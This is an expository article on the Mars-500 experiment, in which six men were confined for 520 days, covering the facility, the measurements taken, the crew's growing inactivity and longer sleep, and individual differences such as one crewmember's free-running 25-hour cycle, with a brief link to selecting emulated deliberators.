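# The Mars-500 experiment: what 520 days of confinement did to six men, and what it implies for choosing emulated people as deliberators

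## The experiment: six men sealed in for 520 days

Mars-500 was a simulated flight to Mars, conducted on the ground in Moscow. In its last and longest stage, six men lived sealed in a facility of 550 cubic metres for 520 days, from 3 June 2010 to 4 November 2011. They kept the facility running, carried out experiments, exercised and simulated a landing on Mars about halfway through. Mission control, the staff who directed the flight from outside, worked in the same building, but messages between them and the crew were artificially delayed for most of the run. All six men finished. The Institute for Biomedical Problems of the Russian Academy of Sciences developed and operated the simulation, and the European Space Agency (ESA) and the China National Space Administration each contributed crew.

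The experiment lasted 520 days because a return trip to Mars takes about that long with conventional propulsion. The planners divided the time into 250 days out, 30 at Mars and 240 back. Nobody had confined a crew for that long before. The longest earlier simulation lasted 240 days, according to *Mars 520-d mission simulation reveals protracted crew hypokinesis and alterations of sleep*, by Basner, Dinges and colleagues. The longest single stay in space, Valery Polyakov's on the Mir station, lasted 437 days. According to ESA's *To the limit of human endurance*, the space agencies wanted to know whether people could stand a year and a half or more in a closed environment, with the same faces and away from family and friends.

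The experiment is also relevant to a proposal for using emulations, which are hypothetical computer models of individual brains, each detailed enough to think and behave as the person would. Under the proposal, emulated deliberators would run fast in a closed environment and reason about humanity's long-term values. Anyone choosing whom to emulate would want to know what long confinement with a few companions does to people and how much its effects vary from person to person. Crews such as this one are among the few groups in which researchers have measured either.

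### The crew

Strictly, the name Mars-500 covers three runs, each with its own crew of six, but most of the literature uses it for only the last. A 14-day run in November 2007 tested the facility and its procedures. Four Russians and two Europeans then spent 105 days inside, from 31 March to 14 July 2009 (ESA, *Mars500 quick facts*). This second crew also helped Basner's group work out how best to collect its data.

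After the 105-day run, ESA advertised for two candidates and two backups for the 520-day run. Training began in Russia on 24 February 2010. In March, four European candidates took a break from training to meet the press in the Netherlands. According to *To Mars and back* (2010), it was still undecided at that point which two of them would take part. The whole crew was announced on 18 May, sixteen days before the hatch closed.

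Russia chose three of the six, ESA two and China one, and each agency did its own medical and psychological screening. The men were healthy and aged 27 to 38, with an average age of 32. Three were engineers and three were physicians; several had a military background, and two had taken part in space simulations before. By design, they resembled the people who live on the International Space Station in age, education and career. They gave written consent, were paid, and could leave at any time. They had also trained together, whereas the groups in the 240-day simulation at the same institute had neither trained jointly nor known one another.

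The men's names were public before the experiment began, which made confidentiality awkward. Basner and colleagues therefore assigned the letters *a* to *f* to the crew at random and reported no result by nationality, age, profession or role. Johannes, Sitev and colleagues (2015) kept the same letters in *Wireless Monitoring of Changes in Crew Relations during Long-Duration Mission Simulation*, so a reader can follow crewmember *d*, for example, from his sleep record to his dealings with the others. Wang, Jing and colleagues (2014) also labelled six individual graphs A to F in *During the Long Way to Mars*, but they did not link those letters to Basner's in their account of methods.

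### The facility

The habitat consisted of four airtight modules connected by corridors. One held the six private sleeping compartments, a community room, the main console, a kitchen and a lavatory. The medical module had a second kitchen and dining room. The third module contained the gym, a greenhouse and the stores. The fourth was a lander of 50 cubic metres, which the crew used only during the simulated stay at Mars. The rest of the time, the six men shared about 500 cubic metres. Next to the lander was an unsealed hall of 1,200 cubic metres, built to resemble the Martian surface, for walks in space suits.

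Air pressure was normal. *Progressive Adaptation in Physical Activity and Neuromuscular Performance during 520d Confinement* (Belavý, Gast and colleagues, 2013) describes how the organisers loaded all food and other consumables before the hatch closed. The diet was almost the same as on the Space Station. There was no internet connection. Some data went out over a local network, and the crew passed memory cards and USB sticks out through the waste unit and blood samples through an air-lock.

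The men were cut off from daylight and weather. They controlled the lighting, their mealtimes and much of their exercise. The fluorescent lamps gave little light in the blue band, between 446 and 477 nanometres, that affects the body's clock most strongly. Without outside cues, the human clock runs slightly longer than 24 hours, and light is the main cue that keeps it matched to the day, a process called circadian entrainment. Inside the facility, the men had only weak lamps, a timetable and their own habits to keep their clocks on a 24-hour day.

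Video cameras monitored the common areas continuously for safety. The men could be out of view only in the sleeping compartments and the areas for washing and personal hygiene.

### The calendar

The crew worked five days and had two off, except when mission control staged an emergency. A working day began at 8:00 with washing and breakfast, followed by a meeting, an inspection of the facility and routine operations until lunch at 13:30. Experiments and physical training filled the afternoon. Supper was at 19:30, and the crew had the rest of the evening free before their scheduled sleep from 23:30 to 8:00. Operations followed 24-hour clock time throughout.

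The main events, from the mission timeline that Basner and colleagues reproduce and, for the two simulated faults, from Wang and colleagues, were these:

| Mission day | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | Hatch closes (3 June 2010) |
| 54 | Communication delay begins |
| 181 | Simulated power emergency |
| 244 | Arrival in Mars orbit |
| 255 | Three of the six land on "Mars" |
| 257–265 | Excursions on the surface |
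| 270 | Landing party rejoins the others |
| 273 | Start of the spiral out of Mars orbit |
| 320 | Simulated communication fault |
| 327 | Start of a one-week drill in crew autonomy |
| 351 | Longest communication delay |
| 470 | Delay ends; switch to voice contact |
| 520 | Hatch opens (4 November 2011) |

For at least two weeks in the middle of the run, the crew lived as two groups of three. One group worked in the lander and on the mock surface while the other group and mission control observed and directed them.

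The delay ranged from 8 seconds to 736 seconds (12 minutes 16 seconds), which it reached on day 351. ESA's *Mars500* page and Belavý and colleagues give 20 minutes instead. Counting the round trip doesn't explain the difference, since twice 736 seconds is more than 24 minutes. The 736-second figure comes from a dated timeline, which is the more specific source. By either figure, the delay was too long for conversation during most of the run, so the men had to write or record video messages and wait for replies.

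To compare the early and late parts of the mission, Basner's group divided the 520 days into four mission quarters of 130 days each. This division is common for long missions, but here it splits the most eventful month between the second and third quarters, because the second quarter ends on day 260, in the middle of the surface excursions.

### The instruments

Much of what follows comes from actigraphy, the recording of movement with a wrist sensor. Each man wore a watch-sized device on his non-dominant arm day and night. Thirty-two times a second, it compared the wrist's acceleration with a running baseline, which filters out constant forces such as gravity. The largest deviation in each second, summed over a minute, gave that minute's activity value. The device also measured the light falling on it. Software classified every minute as active wakefulness, waking rest or sleep, and the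 researchers corrected obvious mistakes by hand. They collected 4.396 million minutes of data from the six men, 98% of what was possible.

A wrist sensor detects stillness rather than sleep, so Basner and colleagues tested the sorting on 22 healthy adults living in an isolated laboratory, where observers and recordings of brain activity showed who was really asleep. Over whole days the software was right 96.4% of the time. During the eight hours in bed, however, it identified only 46.4% of the waking minutes, because a person who lies awake without moving looks like a sleeper. On average it overstated a night's sleep by 26 minutes. Basner and colleagues regard this as a constant error that does not affect comparisons across the mission, and that seems mostly fair. But if a man lay awake in bed for longer as the months passed, the software would have recorded some of the extra time as sleep.

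The PVT-B is a three-minute test of sustained attention, a short form of the psychomotor vigilance test that sleep researchers use. The subject watches a red rectangle on a laptop screen. At random intervals of two to five seconds, a yellow counter appears in it, and he presses the space bar as fast as he can. A response of 355 milliseconds or more counts as a lapse, and one under 130 milliseconds counts as a false start. The test suits repeated use because people hardly improve with practice, and lost sleep reliably makes them slower and more erratic. Each man took it one day a week, once in the morning and once in the evening, while the laptop filmed his face to detect slow eyelid closures. The six men completed all 888 tests over 74 weeks. A good score shows that a man is alert, but it is little evidence of how well he plans, judges or argues.

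*Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission* (Basner, Dinges and colleagues, 2014) describes in full the questionnaires the men filled in around the attention tests. They marked how happy, healthy, tired or stressed they felt on lines 100 millimetres long. Once a week they rated how well each of 37 adjectives described their mood, using the short form of the Profile of Mood States, and completed the Beck Depression Inventory, a standard list of 21 symptoms. The researchers removed the item on suicidal thoughts for reasons of cultural sensitivity, leaving 20. In a weekly conflict questionnaire, the men reported whether they had a conflict with another crewmember or with mission control, either at that moment or in the past seven days, and whether it had been resolved. They did not have to name the other person. No weekly forms were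 missing over the 520 days.

These are the men's own reports about themselves. In the two weeks before the hatch closed, each man completed a scale of social desirability, the tendency to describe oneself more favourably than is accurate, which gave the researchers some indication of how far to trust his answers. Language also complicates the reports, because the three Russians answered in Russian, while the Frenchman, the Italian-Colombian and the Chinese man rated shades of mood in English, presumably a foreign language to them.

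Johannes and colleagues measured relations within the crew more directly. From day 15 on, each man carried a small radio sensor every Tuesday and Friday, usually in his trouser pocket, and six more sensors hung in the main rooms. Every five seconds, each sensor registered which others were within about five metres. The daily totals show how long any two men spent near each other, but not whether they spoke. On the one day when the team checked the sensors against the safety cameras, the two agreed on where the men were in about 96% of cases. Only 89 of the 132 expected days of data were complete through the daytime, mostly because the batteries hadn't been recharged enough.

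The men put the sensors on after breakfast. For a separate study, Carole Tafforin, a co-author of the sensor paper, analysed video of breakfast every other week and measured how often and for how long the men interacted through looks, touch or objects. In another study, the men said about once a month which crewmates they would like to spend their next mission and their next holiday with.

### Ninety-one experiments at once

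These teams shared the crew, as 91 experiments ran during the 520 days. Of these, 34 were in biochemistry, immunology and biology, 21 in psychology, 20 in physiology, and the rest in microbiology and operations. Most were Russian. The experiments required anything from nothing to a great deal of the crew. Wang and colleagues had the men rate 50 photographs in each of eight sessions for how pleasant and how arousing they were, and measured hormones in blood drawn at similar intervals. Belavý and colleagues had them wear a movement sensor on the belt for six days at a time, 13 times, and jump and hop on a force plate in 28 sessions. Experimenters couldn't go in, so one crewmember learned each of Belavý's protocols beforehand and then tested the others and himself.

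The crowding makes it hard to trace a change to confinement alone. From day 439 to day 499, for instance, a separate team sponsored by ESA scheduled daily blue light for the crew, which could be expected to affect the rhythms Basner's group was recording. Agreements between the institute and its partners kept investigators from knowing one another's experiments in full, and Basner's group did not know how much of the scheduled light the men took. The programme also prescribed running in three blocks, the last from day 451 to the end, but the men did not always do the requested amount, and the researchers received no detailed record of what they did.

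### What the simulation lacked

Mars-500 imitated daily life on a space mission well. The crew resembled a real one and knew that the press and public were following it. Food and water were limited, the men did the kind of work astronauts do, and communication with mission control grew slower, as it would on a flight to Mars. The experiment did not reproduce weightlessness, radiation or mortal danger. The organisers had emergency procedures ready but never needed them, and they could have taken a sick man out of the facility at once.

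The men could also have left, which a crew on its way to Mars could not do. Knowing this may have made the confinement easier to bear. Each man also kept choosing to stay, whether for pay, out of pride or for the sake of the others, and people who choose to stay may behave differently from people who have no choice. A real voyage would not necessarily be harder in every way, because danger and a real destination might keep a crew more alert than a simulation can.

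There are three main interpretations of what the instruments recorded. The first is that confinement slows everyone, so almost any group shut in for long enough will move less and rest more. The second is that people differ in stable ways, so the effect of confinement depends mainly on who goes in. The third is that the main strain was between the crew and mission control, rather than among the six men or within any one of them.

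## The view that confinement slows everyone down

The simplest interpretation of Mars-500 is that the habitat affected all six men in much the same way. They moved less, rested more and slept longer, and the trend continued for over a year. If so, the crew's average is the main result, and the causes lie in the surroundings: weak lamps, a lighter workload and too little happening. This interpretation has practical appeal because a space agency can replace lamps and rewrite timetables but can do little about a person's constitution. Basner and colleagues therefore recommend that future ships and Mars dwellings provide light, meals and exercise at suitable hours, to reproduce the signals that keep people on Earth in time with the day.

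### Less movement, more rest, more sleep

Between the first and last quarters of the mission, the crew's active wakefulness fell by 1.12 hours per man per day, or 7.0%. About half of that time went into sleep, which rose by 0.59 hours (8.4%), and the other half into waking rest, which rose by 0.54 hours (50.4%). The percentage increase in waking rest is large because the men started with only a little over an hour of it a day.

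The men also moved less vigorously when they were active. Basner and colleagues call this hypokinesis, a lasting fall in how much and how vigorously a person moves. They found the same shift towards rest and sleep when they analysed nights and daytimes separately, and on days off as well as working days.

The crew's average sleep rose from 7.12 hours a day in the first quarter of the mission to 7.23, 7.50 and 7.71 hours in the next three. In total, the six men slept 673 hours more in the second half than in the first, or about 26 minutes more per man per day. The daily change was modest, but it added up to 112 hours for each man, roughly fifteen nights of sleep.

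A second team, Belavý and colleagues, recorded the decline in movement with a different device, a belt sensor, and found that the acceleration of the trunk fell progressively (p < 0.00001). The distance the men walked fell only slightly, and their walking speed did not fall. Apparently they covered nearly as much ground as before but stood up, sat down and changed pace less often. Their legs also weakened, so that they jumped with less power and hopped with less force, but their grip stayed as strong as before. Most of the loss in the legs came by about day 40 to 80, so, as Belavý's team point out, it did not simply track the slow decline in activity.

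The men's hours of active wakefulness dropped steeply during the first three months, fell slowly for another thirteen, and rose sharply in the last 20 days. Sleep and rest followed the opposite course, except in the middle of the mission. In the 80 days up to and including the simulated landing, average sleep fell from 7.33 to 7.13 hours and the men rated themselves as more tired.

David Dinges, who led the study with Basner, interviewed the men afterwards and learned that they had no sense of having moved less, according to WHYY's *Psychological hazards of exploration*. A crew on a real voyage might therefore fail to report such a change, and mission control would need sensors to detect it.

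### Behavioral torpor

Basner and colleagues describe the pattern as "behavioral torpor". Torpor ordinarily means lethargy, but biologists use the word for a state in which certain mammals and birds let their metabolism and body temperature drop. Basner's group use it only for the outward behaviour of an animal that becomes sedentary and sleeps more when its surroundings demand little of it. They cite migratory birds and other animals that sleep longer in captivity or when days are as short as in winter. They also cite the sleep researcher Jerome Siegel, who views sleep as a form of adaptive inactivity, so that how long an animal sleeps depends on its circumstances as well as its need for recovery.

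The group measured neither metabolism nor body temperature in the crew, so the only link in their data between the men and hibernating animals is that both keep still. One physiological hint comes from another team's heart recordings from the 520-day run, cited by Yuan, Custaud and colleagues (2019) in *Multi-System Adaptation to Confinement During the 180-Day Controlled Ecological Life Support System*. The men's average pulse fell from about 77 to 66 beats a minute by day, and tended to fall from about 60 to 55 at night. But one would expect a slower daytime pulse in men who move less for any reason, so it doesn't show that their bodies had switched into an energy-saving state.

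The term "behavioral torpor" therefore describes the pattern more than it explains it. Preventing the pattern requires knowing which feature of life in the facility produced it, and there are several candidates.

### Workload and lost sleep

The men rated their workload highest in the first quarter and lower afterwards, and their activity followed the same course. A falling workload therefore explains the steep early drop well, but it explains the rest of the mission poorly, because the workload ratings stayed level from the second quarter on while sleep kept increasing in the third and fourth quarters. If work had been what kept the men moving, one would also expect their days off to have changed much less than their working days.

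The ratings are an imperfect guide because they record how heavy the work felt. A man who has inspected the same four modules three hundred times may do the job with fewer steps and still rate it as equally heavy. But this would explain a drop in movement better than an increase in sleep.

Alternatively, the men may have been catching up on sleep. During the first 40 days they averaged under 6.78 hours of sleep, less than in any later 40-day period and close to what astronauts have slept on the Space Shuttle and the Space Station. Basner told WHYY that after three or four weeks the men suddenly had time to sleep as much as they needed, and that some may have been short of sleep in their normal lives. The crew's average reaction times also improved later in the mission, which fits the idea that the extra sleep helped them.

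Recovery can explain a rebound in the second month, and perhaps a new habit of sleeping longer. It can't easily explain a rise that continued into the second year, because people who have slept too little for six weeks don't normally need fifteen months to make up for it.

### Dim light

The light that reached the men's wrists while they were up and active fell by about 26%, from an average of 104.8 lux in the first quarter of the mission to 78.0 in the last. It was below 177 lux for 90% of their waking time. *Sleep in Isolated, Confined, and Extreme (ICE)* (Zivi, De Gennaro and Ferlazzo, 2020) puts an indoor workplace at roughly 300 to 500 lux and direct sunlight at about 100,000. The facility was therefore dim from the first day, and may have become dimmer.

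Evidence from Antarctica makes it plausible that darkness slows people down. In a study covered by Zivi's review, crews who wintered at the German Neumayer station between 2008 and 2014 stayed in bed 48 minutes longer in the dark season and used less energy during the day. In a trial at an Antarctic station, fifteen people slept less when researchers gave them extra blue or white light than they did in the control periods. But long isolation does not lengthen sleep everywhere. Over the year as a whole, the Neumayer crews slept less and less, while the Mars-500 crew in Moscow slept more.

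The fall from 104.8 to 78.0 lux could be a result of the men's torpor as easily as a cause of it. The men controlled the lighting, and the sensor measured only the light where its wearer was, so a man who became less active and sat in his compartment with one lamp on would receive less light. The low starting level is better evidence for the importance of light than the later decline, but it can't by itself explain why the men changed during the mission.

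The blue-light experiment of days 439 to 499 came closest to a test, since it was meant to supply the wavelengths the lamps were weak in. The schedule ran from about 8:00 to 19:00 each day and included red-tinted glasses. Basner and colleagues compared these 60 days with the previous 60 and found no significant difference in sleep or waking.

This is weak evidence against dim light as the main cause. The men may have skipped much of the treatment, and no one in the facility went without it for comparison. It also began more than fourteen months into the mission, and light that would have prevented a habit from forming might not break it later. The light experiment also complicates the main result. It took up nearly half of the last quarter, so comparing the first and last quarters partly means comparing untreated men with men who were supposed to be receiving treatment.

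### Monotony and the cameras

No instrument measured monotony, so the evidence for it is indirect. The trend towards longer sleep halted around the landing, the most eventful part of the mission. Belavý and colleagues also found that the men walked farther and faster at about day 280, just after the simulated departure from Mars, but a block of prescribed running began at nearly the same time and may explain the change. The men walked more during the running blocks throughout the mission, which suggests they could move more when given a reason to, even if it was only an exercise plan.

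Belavý's team also asked the men 38 times during the isolation how well eight adjectives described them, among them "energetic", "powerful" and "communicative". The combined score, which the team used as a measure of motivation, rose slightly, by an amount that chance could explain (p = 0.20). So the men did not feel that they had given up. But a man can think of himself as energetic and still be bored on a particular day, and the questionnaire measured only how the men saw themselves.

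The cameras may also have made the men less active. When Dinges asked them why they often went off to sit in certain rooms, they said they needed privacy from each other and from the scientists and mission controllers who were always watching. Dinges told WHYY that this need for privacy might have contributed to their decreased activity. This is still an effect of the environment that could act on the whole crew, but better lamps would not fix it. An agency would have to watch its crew less, or give them more places to be active unobserved.

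### The last twenty days

From day 500 on, the men moved more vigorously and rested and slept less. Basner and colleagues found a clear difference from both the 60 days of scheduled blue light and the 60 days before those. The men's ratings of their workload did not go up, and mission managers reported that the crew had no additional work but were busy with personal activities in anticipation of the hatch opening.

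This seems to be the most informative evidence on causes. The men had the same rooms, lighting and companions as before, yet within days they reversed much of a change that had built up over more than a year. If a lack of light or exercise had physically slowed them down, they probably would not have recovered so quickly. They seem to have been able to move more all along but to have lacked a reason to.

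Other things also changed near the end. The last running block had begun on day 451, the communication delay had stopped on day 470, and the blue-light schedule finished on day 499, just before the rise. The first two changes came too early to explain a jump at day 500. The end of the blue light doesn't seem to explain it either, because if the light had been holding the men back, they would have been livelier before it started than during it, and they were not.

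If motivation is the main factor, confinement may still have slowed the whole crew, but lighting and regular hours would matter less than giving the crew something to look forward to. It is unclear how far planners could do this in the middle of a long voyage. The men knew that the hatch would open on a certain day and that they would see their families, and no drill or simulated emergency offers anything comparable. The landing was the best that the organisers could provide. It shortened the men's sleep for some weeks but also made them more tired, and afterwards the drift resumed.

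### What the sleep recordings add

A separate team recorded the men's sleep by polysomnography, which uses electrodes to track brain activity and can tell sleep from lying still and light sleep from deep. According to Zivi and colleagues' summary, the team recorded pairs of nights ten weeks before the isolation, four times during it and two weeks after it, and obtained 63 usable recordings. During the isolation, the men took longer to fall asleep and slept for a smaller share of their time in bed. They took longest to fall asleep about a month and a half before the end. Nights of poor sleep became more frequent before the landing and again before the end of the confinement.

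Deep (slow-wave) sleep made up a smaller share of the night after the men came out than it had late in the isolation, and the lighter stage 2 sleep made up a larger share. The review is inconsistent about how quickly the men reached deep sleep. Its text describes a delay that appeared at the start and disappeared before the end, but its table lists a decrease during the isolation, so no conclusion should depend on that measure.

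These results make the 26 minutes of extra sleep less certain, because the wrist sensor often counts lying awake as sleep. If the men lay awake longer towards the end, as the electrodes indicate, that error grew, and some of the extra sleep recorded in the last quarter was time spent lying awake. Recordings from a few nights can't show how much. The crew had certainly become more sedentary, though, since a man lying awake is as still as one asleep.

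### Submariners and a Chinese crew

Submarine crews also live without daylight and cannot leave. In *Sleeping under the Ocean*, polysomnography showed that French nuclear submariners slept 406 minutes on day 21 of their mission and 393 minutes on day 51, with no significant change in total sleep or its stages. According to Zivi's review, the researchers credited the fixed schedule and the control of light and temperature on board. The interval is too short to support the case that fixed schedules and controlled lighting can counter torpor, because sleep in Mars-500 lengthened by less than three minutes a month, a change nobody would detect over 30 days.

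The closest comparison is a 2016 Chinese experiment in which three men and one woman spent 180 days in a sealed facility in Shenzhen. The facility had a volume of 1,340 cubic metres, more than twice that of the one in Moscow, but greenhouses filled two-thirds of it. The crew grew about 70% of their food and recycled nearly all their water. For 36 days in the middle of the experiment, they lived by a Martian day of 24 hours and 40 minutes.

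Yuan and colleagues filmed each of them once a month during about four hours of medical measurements and counted visible acts, such as gestures, changes of posture, smiles and exchanges with others. The rate fell from 2.35 acts a minute in the first month to 1.08 in the second and stayed well below its starting level to the end. Voluntary exercise also fell, from 191 minutes per person in the first month to 72 in the last. The early drop in visible acts and the long low stretch after it resemble the Mars-500 curve, although this was a different crew living under different conditions.

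The resemblance is weaker than it looks. People fidget and talk less during a medical procedure once they are used to it, so part of the drop in acts may reflect familiarity with the measurements. Yuan's team writes that the four adapted to the testing conditions as well as to the confinement. The team also attributes the neglected exercise partly to workload, and skipping the treadmill because of the harvest is hardly a sign of slowing down. The four showed no substantial loss of aerobic fitness. The team measured sleep only with questionnaires, so the experiment cannot show whether the longer sleep seen in Moscow would recur elsewhere.

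Yuan's team suspect that the Mars-500 crew were the more sedentary of the two crews, and that daily work in a greenhouse protects people better than half an hour of exercise. The idea is reasonable and would fit with the importance of having a reason to move. But the two experiments shared no measure of movement and, as the team acknowledge, they differed in length, space, food, workload and crew. Neither had a control group living the same routine outside.

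### One average, six men

The Mars-500 figures for activity and sleep so far have all been crew averages, which can hide men who changed in opposite directions. The crew averaged 26 minutes of extra sleep, but Basner and colleagues note in their psychological paper that one man's sleep decreased during the mission. Based on each man's totals, he lost 16 minutes a day in the second half, while the other five gained about 34 on average.

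The statistical test does not remove this difficulty. Basner's group describe a model that allowed each man his own level of sleep but estimated a single change from quarter to quarter for all of them. A very small p-value then means that the crew's average changed reliably over these 520 days, but one man could still have changed in the opposite direction. The men's sleep also became less alike. In the first quarter, the longest sleeper averaged about an hour more per day than the shortest, and in the last quarter over two hours more. The same lamps, timetable and monotony may have affected all six men, but if they had affected them equally, that gap should have stayed about the same.

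## The view that the differences between the men matter most

The widening gap in sleep suggests that the six men reacted differently to the same surroundings. Basner and colleagues treat such differences as a central finding of their psychological paper. The crew's average scores for depression, stress and low mood were low. But those averages combine men who reported almost nothing wrong with one who had symptoms of depression nearly every week, one who slept too little and one whose days lasted 25 hours.

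Basner's team reported that most of these reactions, good and bad, appeared early and persisted. They conclude that agencies need to learn what predisposes people to react well or badly before choosing a crew. On this view, better lamps and timetables cannot replace careful selection. Basner told The Independent that one of the biggest surprises was the "huge individual differences" in how the men coped with sleep (*The main problem for a manned Mars mission?*).

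### Six profiles

The table gives each man's average sleep per day, with figures for the first and last quarters of the mission in brackets. The vigour scores come from the weekly adjective list and the tiredness scores from the marked lines, both on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Man | Main finding | Hours of sleep | Vigour | Tiredness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | Night sleep plus a lengthening nap | 7.94 (7.57 to 8.61) | 41.3 | 10.1 |
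| *b* | Free-running on a 24.98-hour cycle | 7.55 (6.97 to 7.91) | 48.8 | 12.2 |
| *c* | No disturbance, by the researchers' account | 7.25 (7.21 to 7.45) | 77.0 | 41.8 |
| *d* | No disturbance, by the researchers' account | 7.79 (7.53 to 7.91) | 72.2 | 8.7 |
| *e* | Depressive symptoms in 93% of weeks, at a mild level in 7 of 74 and a moderate level in 1 | 7.26 (6.61 to 7.89) | 22.0 | 37.2 |
| *f* | Worsening insomnia | 6.54 (6.80 to 6.48) | 28.5 | 42.3 |

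*Behavioral and psychosocial changes during a 520-day simulated interplanetary mission to Mars* (Basner, Dinges and colleagues, 2012) had already described three patterns of sleep: an ordinary 24-hour cycle, a 24-hour cycle with a nap, and a cycle of about 25 hours.

Crewmember *a* slept the most. He slept long at night throughout the mission, and his daytime sleep grew by 50.8% in the latter half. He slept more than ten hours in total on about one day in eight, while the four men with ordinary sleep patterns did so on fewer than one day in fifty. None of this seems to have bothered him. His ratings of stress and sickness averaged 0.0, and his ratings of his sleep improved from quarter to quarter.

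Crewmember *e* was the only man who regularly reported symptoms of depression. In most weeks they were too slight to count as even mild depression, and his average score was about 7 points out of a possible 60. A little over half of what he reported was physical. The item he marked most was a change in his sleep, followed by a feeling of being punished, tiredness, guilt and loss of pleasure. His symptoms increased in the second half of the mission. Between the first and last quarters of the mission, his sleep also increased by 75 minutes a day, more than anyone else's. The extra sleep looks like torpor in the crew average, but it may have had a different cause in a man whose mood was sinking.

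Crewmember *f* had trouble falling asleep and was the only man who slept less as the mission went on. If the wrist sensor overstated his sleep by its usual 26 minutes, he slept about 6.1 hours a day, and he may well have slept less, because the sensor can mistake lying still for sleep. He gave the crew's highest ratings for tiredness, stress, poor sleep and workload, and he made most of its errors on the attention test. Most of his trouble was present within the first four months, though, and the later decline took only about 20 minutes off his daily sleep. His sleep was shortest in the third quarter, at 6.33 hours a day, and then recovered slightly. He rated it as poor from the start, and least poor in the last quarter.

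Crew member *d* best supports the case for individual differences. While awake, he was 1.85 times as active as the rest of the crew, though the wrist sensor also counted gestures and fidgeting, so he did not necessarily walk almost twice as far. He slept 7.79 hours, more than anyone except *a*, spent very little time resting awake, and gave his sleep the best ratings of the six. He was this active and well rested in the same rooms and under the same lamps that supposedly slowed everyone down.

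### How one man came to live on a 25-hour day

Crewmember *b* had the strangest record. He was free-running, which means that he slept and woke on a cycle that was not locked to the 24-hour day. In *Mars 520-d mission simulation reveals protracted crew hypokinesis*, Basner, Dinges and colleagues calculated the cycle length that best fitted each man's sleep and waking over 90 days at a time. It was 24 hours for five of the men, but for *b* it averaged 24.98 hours and lengthened from 24.72 to 25.06 hours during the mission.

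On a cycle of 24.98 hours, he fell behind the clock by 0.98 hours a day. After about 12 days (12 ÷ 0.98) he was half a day behind, and his night coincided with everyone else's day. After about 24 days (24 ÷ 0.98) he had lost one whole day and was back in step with the others. He lived through about 500 days of his own during their 520. The Independent reported that his body took noon for midnight "on every 12th day", but this would have happened only about every 24th day, with a return to normal halfway between.

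He still came to breakfast between 8:00 and 10:00 each morning, which left a faint 24-hour rhythm in his data. At times, breakfast must have fallen in the middle of his night.

An unusually slow body clock does not fully explain this. About 99% of healthy adults have a natural period between 23.5 and 24.7 hours, according to Skeldon, Phillips and Dijk (2017), in *The effects of self-selected light-dark cycles and social constraints on human sleep*. At 24.98 hours, *b*'s cycle was longer than that, so something probably pushed his clock later each day, most likely light late in the evening.

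Light can delay or advance the body clock, depending on when it reaches the eye. Bessman, Harrison and colleagues (2026) explain in *Considerations and guidelines for photic measurement in field studies* that light early in the biological night, the hours when the clock promotes sleep, delays the clock, while the same light late in that night or early in the morning advances it. The switch happens around when body temperature is lowest, usually a few hours before waking. In daily life outdoors, bright mornings advance the clock and cancel the small delay that most people would otherwise build up.

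Inside the facility, a man could stay up late with the lamps on. The light delayed his body clock, so the next evening he became sleepy later and kept the lamps on later. The light then reached him at the same point in his biological night and delayed his clock again. Unlike sunset, the lamps followed his schedule, and the morning light was too dim to shift his clock earlier again.

The lamps were dim, but possibly bright enough to do this. In a laboratory experiment described by Bessman and colleagues, 6.5 hours of white light at about 100 lux shifted the body clock half as much as the brightest light could. The Mars-500 crew's average light exposure while awake started close to 100 lux and later fell. The comparison is rough, because the sensors measured light at the wrist rather than the eye, and the lamps gave little blue light. People also differ greatly in their sensitivity to light.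 In another experiment, 6 lux was enough to halve the most sensitive participant's output of melatonin, a hormone released at night, while the least sensitive participant needed about 350 lux. The same lamps could therefore have disrupted one man's clock without affecting another's.

*b*'s sleep began to drift in the first month. About two weeks before the hatch closed, the researchers recorded his sleep on two days. He fell asleep at 00:51 and 02:01, and napped on both days. In the first week of the mission he fell asleep at 02:30 on average, and by the fourth week at 05:12. This was a delay of 54 minutes a week, far slower than the later drift of nearly an hour a day.

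Basner and colleagues infer that *b* was an evening type who was prone to this problem before he went in. He told them afterwards that he often went to bed very late, especially on holidays, and did not find this unusual. The inference is plausible, but it rests on two nights and an interview. For logistical reasons, the team could not collect hormones or genetic markers that could have confirmed it, so nobody can say whether his internal clock kept the same 25-hour cycle as his sleep.

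Older experiments make *b* look less strange. *Precision Light for the Treatment of Psychiatric Disorders* describes one in which Czeisler and his associates let two young men in isolated apartments choose when to sleep, eat and switch on the lights. Both drifted into days of about 25 hours. The researchers then took control of the lighting and imposed a 24-hour cycle of bright light and near darkness, which both men were following within days. When the men regained control of the lighting, they drifted again. According to *Lengthened circadian rhythms in mice with self-controlled ambient light intensity*, most studies that isolated people from time cues let them control their lighting, and the participants showed a rhythm of about 25 hours.

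By that standard, *b* did what people usually do when they control their own lamps, and the five men who stayed on a 24-hour day need explaining as much as he does. Unlike the men in the apartments, they had a timetable, colleagues who expected them at work and one another's company at supper. These were available to *b* too, but they did not keep him on a 24-hour day.

Mathematical models support the same conclusion. In Skeldon and colleagues' model, evening light makes it harder for the body clock to keep to a 24-hour day when nobody enforces a waking time, and people with slow clocks are the most susceptible. In one case they worked out, every additional 10 lux in the evening required twice as much daytime light to compensate. *Extracting Circadian and Sleep Parameters from Longitudinal Data in Schizophrenia* describes simulations for a participant whose rhythm was no longer synchronised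 to the 24-hour day. Raising the peak daytime light from 160 to 795 lux restored the 24-hour rhythm in the model, and so did lowering the evening light from 30 to 7 lux. In Mars-500 the light was nearly always closer to 160 lux than to 795.

This weakens *b* as an example of a difference that lies in the person. If the models are right, his late habits and the dim facility produced the problem together, and either a different man or different lighting would have prevented it. However, the scheduled blue light of days 439 to 499 should have helped him, and he was still on a cycle of nearly 25 hours in the last month. But he may not have taken all of it, and light given at fixed clock times to a man whose body clock is free-running will sometimes come at a point in his biological night when it delays him further.

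### How steady the differences were

To measure how consistently the men differed, Basner and colleagues used the intraclass correlation, the share of all variation in a measure that comes from steady differences between people:

ICC = *B* ÷ (*B* + *W*)

Here *B* is the variance between the men's long-run averages, and *W* is the variance of each man's ratings around his own average. The ICC would be 1 if each man gave the same rating every week but no two men gave the same one, and 0 if all six had the same average and their ratings varied only from week to week.

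For example, the men's average vigour ratings ran from 22.0 for *e* to 77.0 for *c*, with a variance of about 500. The published standard errors imply that a typical man's weekly ratings had a variance of about 150 around his own average. The ICC is therefore about 500 ÷ 650, or 0.77.

| Measure | ICC |
|---|---|
| Mental fatigue | 0.79 |
| Vigour | 0.77 |
| Unhappiness | 0.75 |
| Overall mood disturbance | 0.70 |
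| Depression score | 0.68 |
| Stress | 0.67 |
| Tiredness | 0.56 |
| Poor sleep quality | 0.51 |
| Anger | 0.29 |
| Workload | 0.21 |

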